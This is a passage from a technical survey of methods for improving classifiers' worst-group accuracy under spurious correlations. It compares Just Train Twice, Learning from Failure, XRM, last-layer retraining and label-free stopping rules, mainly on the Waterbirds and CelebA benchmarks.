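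*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore et al., 2025) describes the exceptions as memorised "within very few epochs", after which the model no longer gives different signals for exceptions and other examples. The number of epochs means little by itself, though, since Just Train Twice can use 60 on Waterbirds and one on CelebA.

The last images to leave the error set are unlikely to be a representative sample of the exceptions. If a landbird on land is mislabelled "waterbird", both the bird and the background point away from the label, so the model can fit the image only by memorising it. In a correctly labelled image of a waterbird on land, the bird matches the label, so anything the model learns about birds helps to move the image out of the error set. A late error set may therefore consist mostly of mislabelled images, if the dataset has many. This is an inference from how the features work,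 and counting each kind of image in the error set at every epoch would be a better test.

### How much the stopping time matters

Just Train Twice works well on Waterbirds when the identification model trains for 40 to 60 epochs. Liu and colleagues found this range by varying the number of epochs, T, between 20 and 100. Worst-group accuracy was lower on both sides of the range, which they attribute to less informative error sets. Although this identification model learns very slowly, less than doubling its training time was enough to lower worst-group accuracy.

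If λ_up stayed at 100 throughout that experiment, some of the fall at high T could come from too little total weight on the error set, because a smaller set needs a larger λ_up to have the same influence. Retuning λ_up for each T would separate this effect from the loss of information.

Pezeshki and colleagues report how early stopping affects methods that divide the training data by a first model's errors. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy peaked at 79% when the first model stopped training at exactly the right time, and it was 68% without early stopping. Their ERM baseline reached 61%, so omitting early stopping lost 11 of the 18 points gained over ERM.

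The 7 points probably survived because the second stage forms one group for each combination of label and inferred environment, where the environment records whether the first model was wrong. If the first model makes no mistakes, the only groups left are the two labels, "landbird" and "waterbird". In the same paper, group DRO with class labels in place of groups scored 67.3%, almost the same as the 68% without early stopping. If the second stage behind the 68% was also group DRO, the remaining gain came only from treating the two classes separately.

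These results all come from one dataset, Waterbirds, which has an unusually small worst group, but they agree with each other and with the error curves of Hu and colleagues. Lokhande and colleagues add that users must recheck such settings on every new dataset, which raises the problem of how to choose T without group labels.

### Can a larger upweight factor make up for depletion?

Suppose the identification model has trained too long and only 6 of the 56 waterbirds on land remain in the error set, instead of 49. With λ_up = 100, the group's total number of appearances in the second training set drops from 4,907 to 650. To give the selected pictures the same total weight as before, λ_up would have to rise about eightfold:

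$$\lambda_{\text{up}}=\frac{49\times 100}{6}\approx 817$$

The total is then right, but almost all of it falls on six pictures. A standard formula for the effective number of examples in a weighted sample is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For this group it gives about 49 in the original case and about 6 in the depleted one. The weighted average of any feature over the group, such as how much of the picture the bird fills, would then be nearly three times as noisy. The final model also trains on each of the six pictures 817 times per epoch, so it could easily memorise those particular birds and forests without learning what waterbirds have in common.

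The factor applies to everything else in the error set too. If ten mislabelled images were still there, they would appear a total of 8,170 times per epoch, compared with 4,902 for the six waterbirds on land. A larger λ_up can restore the amount of extra weight but not the variety of the examples, and it increases the harm from every wrongly selected example. The proposed fixes for depletion therefore mostly change the identification model or the signal taken from it.

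### The soft weights of Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure has no error set that memorisation could empty, but its weights depend on the biased model's losses, so memorisation affects them too. The 7 from the earlier example, in the usual colour of another digit, started with 38 times the weight of an ordinary 7. The table shows how its weight changes if the biased model gradually memorises it while everything else stays the same, including the debiased model's probability of 0.2 for the correct label.

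| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Biased model's loss | Weight of the off-colour 7 | Relative to an ordinary 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.741 | 38 times |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.589 | 31 times |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.301 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.061 | 3.2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.3 times |

Soft weights have an advantage in the middle of this range. Just Train Twice would drop the image as soon as the probability of its correct label passed one half, whereas Learning from Failure still gives it 16 times the weight of an ordinary 7. But once the biased model has fully memorised the image, its weight falls to a third of an ordinary 7's. The debiased model hasn't learned the image yet, and its high loss on it makes the weight even smaller. The method then gives the least weight to the exceptions the debiased model most needs to learn.

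If both networks eventually fit every training example, each weight is a ratio of two losses near zero, and small accidental differences between the networks can determine it. Learning from Failure applies a moving average to the losses, but this doesn't preserve the early signal for long. With a decay of 0.7, an old loss counts for less than 3% after ten updates.

Generalised cross-entropy should delay this overfitting, but Hu and colleagues found that it doesn't prevent it. When they ran the same 30-epoch experiment with this loss, the error rates on the bias-conflicting training images also fell.

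*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* reports that, on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and a biased version of CelebA, the biased classifier got more of the bias-conflicting images right as training continued, yet its average cross-entropy on them rose. The paper conjectures that the classifier gave lower and lower probabilities to the correct labels of the images it still got wrong, because generalised cross-entropy gives those images very little weight.

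The gradient formula fits this conjecture. With q = 0.7, the gradient p^q(1 − p) is largest at a probability of about 0.41, where it is eight times its value at 0.01. An exception whose probability gets near 0.41, perhaps because it resembles other training images, receives a strong push towards its correct label, while one that stays near zero receives almost none. In Learning from Failure, the weights of some exceptions would then collapse while others stayed close to 1. The average loss on the exceptions could look acceptable throughout, even as the extra weight fell on fewer and fewer images.

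## Who decides when to stop, and does that require group labels?

The user of Just Train Twice decides when to stop by trial and error. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels to choose T, λ_up, the learning rate and the penalty on large parameters. Neither network trains on the group labels, but they determine which model the user keeps.

### Tuning for average accuracy

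The obvious substitute is average accuracy on the validation set, which needs no group labels. Liu and colleagues tried this on two datasets and got far worse results. The table gives worst-group accuracies. The ERM figures in the "average" column come from *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* by Bao and Barzilay (2022), who also tuned without group labels. The last column has the figures Pezeshki and colleagues list for use without group labels.

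| Method | Dataset | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average | No group labels (Pezeshki) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Waterbirds | 72.6% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| ERM | CelebA | 47.2% | 41.1% | 54.3% |
| Learning from Failure | Waterbirds | 78.0% | 44.1% | 75.0% |
| Learning from Failure | CelebA | 77.2% | 24.4% | 53.0% |
| JTT | Waterbirds | 86.7% | 62.5% | 71.2% |
| JTT | CelebA | 81.1% | 40.6% | 48.3% |

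When tuned for average accuracy, JTT does slightly worse than ERM, and Learning from Failure does much worse. Liu and colleagues found that this tuning typically favours a weaker penalty and more epochs. Both make depletion more likely, which may be why JTT is so close to ERM.

Blond men, the worst group on CelebA, appear in only 182 of the 19,867 validation images, so raising accuracy on them from 40.6% to 81.1% adds less than 0.4 points to the average. JTT's average accuracy is 7.6 points below ERM's, so a user who tunes for the average will reject the settings that help blond men.

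On Waterbirds, average accuracy favours ERM if the groups are weighted by their training shares. A plain average over images with balanced backgrounds, like those in the validation set, would be about 86% for the ERM model of Liu and colleagues and higher for JTT, whose worst-group accuracy is 86.7%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that its method can do well on Waterbirds when its settings are chosen by mean validation accuracy, provided the validation data resemble the test data. A user who sets aside some of the training data for validation wouldn't have such a set.

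The two sets of figures without group labels differ by about 8 points for JTT and about 30 for Learning from Failure. Pezeshki and colleagues mark theirs as "original numbers", but they don't match those of Liu and colleagues. The selection rule may be the reason, because when group labels are missing, Yang and colleagues choose models by accuracy on the worst class instead of the average, which could well give higher figures. Neither paper confirms this. In both sets, JTT is still at least 15 points below its accuracy with group labels.

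### How many labelled images are enough?

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on smaller validation sets. The worst-group image counts in this table are estimates that assume each smaller set kept the original proportions.

| Validation set | Waterbirds images (waterbirds on land) | Worst-group accuracy | CelebA images (blond men) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,199 (133) | 86.7% | 19,867 (182) | 81.1% |
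| One fifth | 240 (27) | 84.0% | 3,973 (36) | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 119 (13) | 86.9% | 1,987 (18) | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 60 (7) | 76.0% | 993 (9) | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but JTT lost about 11 points with half as many. The success with 119 is surprising because only 13 of them show waterbirds on land, so one image changes the measured accuracy on that group by almost 8 points, and the standard error is about 9 points. A measurement this rough can still rule out very bad settings, such as those selected by tuning on average accuracy, but it can't reliably separate good settings from slightly better ones, so luck probably played some part.

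The threshold may also depend on the method. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Waterbirds with BAM, a variant of JTT that makes the first model more biased. BAM's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.8% with the full set to 88.4% with a tenth of it and 86.2% with a twentieth.

### Better uses for the same labels

Pezeshki and colleagues object that a validation set with group labels defeats the purpose of these methods, which is to find the groups without human help. They add that such labels would be enough to retrain a network's last layer and get excellent worst-group accuracy directly.

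That alternative is deep feature reweighting, or DFR, which Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed. A network's last layer combines the features that the earlier layers compute into a score for each label. DFR replaces only this layer:

1. Train a network on the full training set with ERM.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
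3. Take all the validation examples from the smallest group and equally many random ones from each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to this balanced set by logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore most features.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws and average the weights.

The only setting to choose is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues choose it by fitting on one half of the validation set and testing on the other, then refit on the whole set. On Waterbirds, each balanced set has 532 images, 133 from each group.

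This can work only if the network has learned to recognise birds despite relying on backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. An ERM network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained without any exceptions to the correlation went from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned the bird features, but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

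Bao and Barzilay suggest another use for the labels, one they say the field had overlooked. They train a network on the validation set to predict the spurious attribute, use its predictions to assign every training example to a group, and then run group DRO. The predictor is 94.8% accurate on Waterbirds, 97.7% on CelebA and 99.9% on MultiNLI. The table compares both approaches with JTT and gives average accuracy in brackets.

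| Dataset | JTT | DFR | Group DRO with predicted groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% (93.3%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 88.2% (91.4%) |
| CelebA | 81.1% (88.0%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (91.4%) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% (78.6%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (79.9%) |
| CivilComments | 69.3% (91.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | Not reported |

Both approaches beat JTT on every dataset where they were compared with it, although DFR's lead on CivilComments is less than a point. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that anyone who has group labels should use them to find a better model instead of only tuning settings.

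The Waterbirds result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, point out that Waterbirds is the only one of the four datasets whose validation set has a different mix of groups from its training set. They retrained the last layer on validation data with balanced classes and no group labels, and got 92.6% on Waterbirds, about the same as the 92.4% from their own version of DFR, because the backgrounds were already balanced. Group labels clearly help on CelebA, where the validation set is as unbalanced as the training set. Retraining without them reached only 73.7% there, compared with 87.0% for DFR.

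The reply to the objection is that labelling a validation set takes far less work than labelling the training set. JTT needed 119 labelled images on Waterbirds, about a fortieth of the number in the training set, and 993 on CelebA, less than a hundredth. This is a good answer on labelling effort, but a smaller validation set doesn't make the spurious correlation easier to identify, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that identifying it may be difficult in real applications.

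Tuning may not be the best use of the group labels, even though it needs few of them. It might be when there are very few, because choosing between a handful of settings should need less data than refitting the last layer, as DFR does. A group-balanced set drawn from 119 Waterbirds images would have only about 52 images, and the last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 features as input. Comparing JTT and DFR on the same 119 images would test this.

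Most newer methods still use group labels for validation. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) lists JTT, DFR and SPARE among those that do. *ProME* (2026) uses group labels first to refit the last layer of each saved version of a network on group-balanced validation data, and then to choose the version with the best worst-group accuracy after the refit.

### Stopping rules that need no group labels

Li and colleagues propose choosing the model whose accuracy is most similar across classes. For C classes, they average the accuracy differences over all pairs:

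$$\text{ClassDiff}=\frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}}\sum_{1\le i<j\le C}\left|\text{Acc}(i)-\text{Acc}(j)\right|$$

On Waterbirds, ClassDiff is the gap between accuracy on waterbirds and accuracy on landbirds, so it needs only class labels. Li and colleagues prove that if no two groups differ in accuracy by more than ε, ClassDiff is at most ε, so a small ClassDiff is necessary for the groups to have similar accuracy. The table shows how much worst-group accuracy they lost by using ClassDiff instead of group labels.

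| Method | Selection rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Worst-group accuracy | 86.8% | 78.7% | 68.1% | 77.7% |
| JTT | ClassDiff | 87.1% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 77.7% |
| BAM | Worst-group accuracy | 89.2% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| BAM | ClassDiff | 89.1% | 80.1% | 70.8% | 79.3% |

The largest loss is 3.4 points, much smaller than the drop under average tuning. Li and colleagues also varied the class and group sizes in artificial datasets. In every setting, worst-group accuracy tended to be high when ClassDiff was low.

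However, a small ClassDiff does not guarantee high worst-group accuracy. On the Waterbirds validation set, a classifier that used only the background would get half of each class right (467 of 933 landbirds and 133 of 266 waterbirds), so its ClassDiff would be almost zero, and so would its worst-group accuracy. This can matter for real networks too. The ERM model in Just Train Twice gets about 86% of landbirds and 84% of waterbirds right when backgrounds are balanced. Its ClassDiff is less than 2 points, but its worst-group accuracy is 14 points below JTT's.

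ClassDiff may have worked so well because Li and colleagues had few bad models to choose from. They took most of their general settings from earlier work, including JTT, where Liu and colleagues had used group labels to choose them. They kept a strong penalty on large parameters in the second training on Waterbirds, whereas tuning for average accuracy tends to weaken it. They also needed a manual correction on Waterbirds, where ClassDiff sometimes fluctuated abnormally after the first 30 epochs, so they ignored any result where it had changed by more than 10 points since the previous measurement. ClassDiff looks useful for deciding when to stop within a reasonable range of settings, but it is less clear whether it can find that range.

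Another option is to measure worst-group accuracy on inferred groups. Bao and Barzilay train one network to split the data so that a second network, trained on one part, does as badly as possible on the other. Constraints keep the label proportions similar and prevent either part from becoming too small. Bao and Barzilay then use the parts in place of the spurious attribute, both to train with group DRO and to choose the model. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 72.1% on MultiNLI, about as good as JTT with group labels. It is unclear how much of this comes from the selection rule, since the training method also changed. The approach is also slow. Pezeshki and colleagues needed about 20 hours to split Waterbirds, and changing two settings moved worst-group accuracy by up to 7 points in either direction. Their own method, XRM, chooses its settings by counting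 the training labels it has flipped.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) repeatedly refines its inferred groups and estimates worst-group accuracy on them after each round. It stops when the estimate p falls below the best so far, p*, by more than sampling error would explain:

$$p^*-p>1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

where n_worst is the number of validation examples in the worst inferred group. On UMNIST, one of its test datasets, the estimate followed the true worst-group accuracy less closely during training, but the selected model still reached 93.7%.

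### Stopping points from research on noisy labels

People who train networks on data with wrong labels face a similar problem, because they want to stop before the network memorises those labels. Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data*, look for the stopping point in the training accuracy alone. It jumps up and down while the network is learning from the correct labels, and becomes smoother as the network starts to fit the wrong ones. Their algorithm, AutoTSP, works as follows:

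1. Record how much training accuracy rises or falls in each epoch.
2. Add up the rises over blocks of five to seven epochs, and do the same for the falls.
3. Find the first block with below-average rises and the first with below-average falls. The stopping point should lie between them.
4. Within that range, choose the point with the strongest run of gains, after subtracting a penalty for epochs with very small gains.

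The tests of AutoTSP used a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with between 20% and 50% of the labels deliberately made wrong. In all eight tests, AutoTSP came within 2 points of the best test accuracy reached at any epoch, and in four it matched the best exactly. Training to the end left accuracy between 4 and 27 points below the best.

A simpler rule from the same field is to stop when training accuracy equals the share of correct labels. The equivalent for JTT would be the share of bias-aligned examples, which is 95% on Waterbirds. The identification model that Liu and colleagues selected using group labels made about 258 mistakes, for a training accuracy of 94.6%. The two figures are close, but this may be partly a coincidence, since more than half of those mistakes were on bias-aligned images. The rule also requires the user to know the share of bias-aligned examples.

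AutoTSP doesn't need that number, but it would be harder to use on a spurious correlation. Memorising all 240 exceptions in Waterbirds raises training accuracy by only 5 points, a much smaller effect than memorising half the labels in a dataset. AutoTSP also looks for the point of best test accuracy, which may not be when the model's mistakes are most informative. On CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT's identification model trains for only one or two epochs, so AutoTSP would have to track changes within an epoch instead of over blocks of five or more.

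## Can the model be judged on examples it has not trained on?

Stopping rules are meant to end the identification model's training before it memorises the exceptions. Another approach trains the model to the end but tests it only on images it was not trained on.

A network can learn to classify a training photograph of a waterbird on land correctly by memorising the arrangement of leaves in it. A network that never trained on that photograph gets no help from the leaves, so it still predicts "landbird" if it relies on the background. Mistakes on held-out images therefore persist through long training, unless the network learns to recognise the birds.

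The simplest version is to split the training set in half, train a network on each half, and collect each network's mistakes on the other half. Every training image then has a prediction from a network that didn't train on it.

### Why held-out mistakes alone are not enough

An ordinary network relies only partly on the shortcut. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that it would correctly classify roughly half of the rarest group even when the images are unseen, and those correctly classified images would be grouped with the bias-aligned ones.

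The table gives a rough estimate of the problem on Waterbirds, made by applying the error rates Kumar measured on new images to the training counts. Networks trained on half the data would probably make more mistakes.

| Group | Training images | Held-out mistakes (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 24 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 41 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 68 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 11 |

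These mistakes include only 65 of the 240 exceptions, compared with about 118 in the error set of Just Train Twice. Most of the misclassified waterbirds are on water, so a group made up of them would still favour a classifier that uses the background.

The estimate is more encouraging for simple upweighting. If JTT repeated these 144 images 100 times, the background alone would predict the correct label for 65% of the second training set, close to the 61% for JTT's own error set. Plain held-out mistakes might therefore work reasonably well in JTT's second step, without a precise stopping time. Pezeshki and colleagues wanted groups for group DRO, which needs a cleaner separation.

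### Cross-risk minimisation

Their method, cross-risk minimisation or XRM, makes the two networks more biased as they train. It calls them twins, and works as follows:

1. A coin toss assigns each training example to one of the twins.
2. Both twins predict a label for every example. The held-out prediction is the one from the twin that doesn't train on that example.
3. Each twin updates its parameters on its own half, with a cross-entropy loss that gives every class equal weight.
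4. The algorithm replaces some labels with the held-out predictions, choosing confident predictions more often.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until training converges.

If the held-out twin gives its predicted label a probability of p, and there are C classes, the probability of a replacement is

$$P(\text{flip})=\left(p-\frac{1}{C}\right)\frac{C}{C-1}$$

This is 0 for a pure guess and 1 for a certain prediction. It has no effect if the prediction agrees with the current label.

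Suppose twin A trains on a picture of a waterbird on land, and twin B gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95. With two classes, the flip probability is (0.95 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.9, so twin A will very likely train on the label "landbird" at its next step. If twin B gave "landbird" only 0.6, the flip probability would be 0.2. At the start of training, both twins give each class a probability near 0.5, so almost no labels flip.

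The draw happens again at every step, so even low-confidence mistakes usually lead to a flipped label if they persist. At a flip probability of 0.2 per step, a label has an 89% chance of flipping at least once in ten steps. Confidence therefore mostly affects how soon a label changes. A label can also change back if the held-out twin later predicts the original one.

Once the picture's label flips to "landbird", twin A can fit it using the background alone, without memorising the picture, which now reinforces the shortcut. Twin A then relies more on backgrounds, so it makes more confident mistakes on the exceptions in twin B's half, and those labels flip too. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Learning from Failure only weakens the influence of exceptions on its biased model, whereas XRM makes them strengthen the bias.

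On Waterbirds, the flips happened almost entirely in the two rare groups, and their number levelled off during training. A test on artificial images gives more direct evidence. Each image had a handwritten digit above a piece of clothing, and the digit matched the label 99% of the time. Pezeshki and colleagues compared each network's outputs with and without the digit. An ordinary network relied mainly on the digit but also somewhat on the clothing, while the XRM network relied almost entirely on the digit. When a model was then trained using group DRO with XRM's groups, removing the digit barely changed its outputs.

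Pezeshki and colleagues also tried XRM without held-out predictions and without flipping. They found both parts essential but gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much worse held-out mistakes would work without flipping.

### From flipped labels to groups

XRM has its own settings, such as the learning rate. Pezeshki and colleagues try ten combinations and keep the one that ends training with the most labels changed from the originals. They reason that each changed label marks a confident mistake on a held-out example, a sign that the model relies on the shortcut.

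Many flips can also be a sign of a bad classifier. A twin that confidently answered "landbird" every time would flip the label of every waterbird. Pezeshki and colleagues throw out runs that misclassify an entire class, but less extreme failures could pass this check. On Waterbirds, at least, choosing the setting with the most flips worked well. It led to 87.3% worst-group accuracy, and quite different settings did nearly as well.

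The trained twins f_a and f_b then divide the data by a cross-mistake rule, which uses the original label y:

$$e(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f_a(x)\neq y \text{ or } f_b(x)\neq y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Pezeshki and colleagues call the two values environments. Exactly one twin held out each training example, so the other twin can't hide a mistake by memorising it. Neither twin has trained on the validation examples, so the rule works for them as well. (The short program in the paper's appendix overwrites the training labels as it flips them and then applies the rule to the overwritten labels. Anyone copying it should save the originals first.)

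Combining the two environments with the two bird labels gives four inferred groups. Group DRO trains a new network on the full training set with these groups, and its settings are chosen using the inferred validation groups. Human group labels are used only in the final test. An XRM run takes about as long as ordinary training, which is ten minutes on Waterbirds.

### How close does XRM come to human labels?

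Group DRO with XRM's groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues report an average of 80.4% on the four standard benchmarks, compared with 80.6% using human labels. The paper's conference version repeats these averages in its text but has different numbers in its tables. The table below gives both sets of table numbers, all for group DRO and averaged over ten runs.

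| Dataset | Class labels only | Human groups | XRM groups | Human groups (conference version) | XRM groups (conference version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.8% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 70.1% |
| MetaShift | 72.5% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
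| ImageNetBG | 78.3% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| ColorMNIST | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% | 10.2% | 69.5% |

In the conference version, XRM averages 79.4% on the four benchmarks, compared with 81.4% for human labels, and human labels do better on every dataset except ColorMNIST. In the other version, XRM is behind human labels on MultiNLI, CivilComments and MetaShift. These results suggest that XRM does far better than class labels alone and comes within a few points of human labels, but doesn't match them on every dataset.

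The large gain on ColorMNIST is less impressive than it looks. The human labels there divide the data into two collections without recording which digits have an unusual colour. Colour goes with the label 80% of the time in one collection and 90% in the other, so a network can do well on both by using colour. XRM's groups separate the images where colour and label disagree from the rest. This works because colour is the wrong feature to use in this dataset, and in versions where colour is the right one, XRM does worse than ERM.

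Human labels also have a clearer advantage when the second stage is simpler than group DRO. Reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight, reached 87.3% on Waterbirds with human groups and 82.0% with XRM's. Subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest, reached 87.1% and 77.7%. On CivilComments, subsampling reached 71.1% with human groups and 44.6% with XRM's. JTT's upweighting is more like reweighting than group DRO, so these results may better indicate how XRM's groups would work in JTT's second step.

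XRM's lead over other methods without group labels is also uncertain. Pezeshki and colleagues name JTT as the runner-up in their text, with an average of 58.9%, but they also list BAM, the variant of JTT with a more biased first model, at 79.8%, which is between XRM's two averages. The BAM figures come from Li and colleagues, whose CivilComments results were unusually high for JTT as well, so we can't tell from this comparison which method is better.

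### Half of a small minority

Splitting the data leaves each twin with about 28 of the 56 waterbirds on land, though chance could easily give one 22 and the other 34. Having fewer of these exceptions partly helps in finding them, because a twin that sees fewer waterbirds on land has less opportunity to learn that the background is an unreliable cue.

But each twin also trains on half as many ordinary images, so it will get more of the difficult ones wrong, and these end up in the same groups as the exceptions. On image datasets, Pezeshki and colleagues limit this problem by training only a linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained network. The final model doesn't lose any training data, because group DRO trains it on all 4,795 images.

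Wrong labels are a harder problem, because a good held-out prediction will disagree with a wrong label no matter how long the model trains. CrossSplit, an earlier method for data with wrong labels, treats confident held-out mistakes as evidence that the label is wrong, while XRM treats them as evidence of a shortcut. We can't tell from the prediction alone which explanation is right.

### Memorisation-aware training

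XRM turns each held-out prediction into a yes-or-no decision about whether the example is an exception. Memorisation-aware training, or MAT, which Bayat and colleagues propose, keeps the probabilities and never forms groups. It takes the held-out outputs of trained XRM twins and adds a correction to the final model's scores during training:

$$J_{\text{MAT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\left(\text{softmax}\big(f(x_i;\theta)+\log \bar p(\cdot\mid x_i)\big),\,y_i\right)$$

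Here f gives a score for each label, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and ℓ is cross-entropy. The correction uses calibrated held-out probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k}p(y\mid k)\,p_{\text{out}}(k\mid x)$$

where p_out(k | x) is the twin's held-out probability for label k, and p(y | k) is how often y is the true label when the twins predict k. A temperature setting controls how sharp p_out is.

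On Waterbirds, for example, suppose the twins use only the background and are always certain. They predict "landbird" for all 3,554 pictures with a land background, but 56 of these show waterbirds, so the calibrated probability of "waterbird" is 1.6%. The table shows the loss on each group when the final model itself gives both labels the same score. Without the correction, the loss would be 0.69 for all four groups.

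| Group | Calibrated probability of the correct label | Loss with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.4% | 0.02 |
| Waterbird on water | 85.2% | 0.16 |
| Landbird on water | 14.8% | 1.91 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.6% | 4.15 |

The correction already contains all the information the background gives about the label, so the final model gains little by learning that information again. It can still lower its loss by learning to recognise birds. For a waterbird on land, its "waterbird" score must be 4.1 higher than its "landbird" score for the corrected probability to reach one half. After training, the model classifies new images without the correction.

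The model could still succeed by memorising individual pictures, but Bayat and colleagues found that its memorisation scores on Waterbirds were lower than those of a model trained with ERM, and similar for rare and common groups. The next table compares worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Group labels for validation? | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRM with group DRO | No | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 72.2% |
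| MAT | No | 88.1% | 89.9% | 73.0% | 68.1% |
| MAT | Yes | 88.1% | 90.5% | 74.6% | 74.0% |

Without group labels, MAT is about a point better than XRM with group DRO on two datasets and four points worse on CivilComments. The one-point gains are within the variation between runs. Group labels for the validation set recover the loss on CivilComments, so it probably comes from the choice of settings and stopping time. MAT is simpler because it needs no groups for training, but it still needs trained XRM twins, and it uses XRM's inferred groups for validation when there are no human-labeled groups.

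Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting scores has a more lasting effect than reweighting examples. In a small experiment with logistic regression on 100 points, reweighting changed the path of training but not the final classifier, while shifts led to a different classifier. But those shifts grew in proportion to the model's parameters, whereas the corrections in MAT are fixed. Once an example is well fitted, a fixed shift of b against its label has almost the same effect as multiplying its loss by e^b. The experiment therefore doesn't show that MAT's corrections would still affect the classifier after very long training, and the published algorithm does stop early.

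### Retraining the last layer on a separate split

Held-out examples can also be used to train part of the final model directly. Deep feature reweighting refits a network's last layer on validation data. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) introduced a similar method at about the same time. The method trains a network with ERM on one part of the data, then retrains its last layer with group DRO on the rest. Unlike XRM, it requires group labels for the second part.

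They also tested whether the second part of the data has to be unseen. On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on a separate 30% of the training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.6%, compared with 75.2% when they used the same data for both stages. On CelebA, the figures were 90.6% and 69.2%. Their explanation is that a network already has a low loss on images it has memorised, so retraining on them changes the last layer little, and the features of these images may not resemble those of new images from the same group.

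Here the size of the split affects the final model. With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, the second part has about six waterbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy was 83.5%, with large differences between runs. With 30% it has about 17, and going up to 50% didn't help further. Retraining the whole network with group DRO on the 30% split reached 79.8%, compared with 90.2% for retraining only the last layer. A linear layer can be refit on this few images, but a full network apparently needs more.

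Automatic feature reweighting, or AFR, which Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closer to JTT because it needs no group labels for training. It gives each held-out example a weight proportional to

$$\beta_y\,e^{-\gamma \hat p}$$

where p̂ is the first network's probability for the correct label, β_y balances the classes and γ sets how strongly mistakes count. With γ = 4, an example at p̂ = 0.05 gets about 37 times the weight of one from the same class at 0.95. The first network can't have memorised these examples, so its training time should matter less than in JTT. With validation group labels for tuning, AFR reached 90.4% on Waterbirds and 82.0% on CelebA, compared with JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%.

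Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that unseen data isn't enough by itself to produce such results. They kept the amount of data fixed and separately varied the ratio of rare to common groups in the training data and in the held-out data used for retraining. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data. When both had the same mix of groups, retraining either matched ERM to within the variation between runs or did worse on all four standard benchmarks.

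This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' findings, because both of their tests used group DRO to correct the balance. Unseen examples seem to make rebalancing more effective, but a method still needs some way to balance the groups. AFR does this by giving extra weight to mistakes. Hill and colleagues note that without this extra weight (γ = 0), AFR only balances the classes. They expect deep feature reweighting, which balances the groups exactly, to set a rough upper limit on the performance of last-layer methods that have to infer the balance without group labels.

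## Can the identification model be kept from learning the exceptions, or read by another signal?

Held-out predictions avoid memorisation because each one comes from a model that did not train on that example. Other methods change how the identification model trains, so that it learns the shortcut but not the exceptions. Others let it learn both and use a signal other than its final mistakes to find the exceptions.

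### Making the first model more biased

Lee and colleagues argue that the exceptions act like wrong labels and keep the biased model in Learning from Failure from becoming fully biased. To test this, they used the true bias labels to delete part of the biased model's training data and trained the debiased model on the full set. The table gives the test accuracy of Learning from Failure when 1% of the full data are exceptions.

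| Aligned images kept | Exceptions kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 58.5% | 62.1% | 53.1% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.9% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.8% | 75.9% | 63.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 60.8% |

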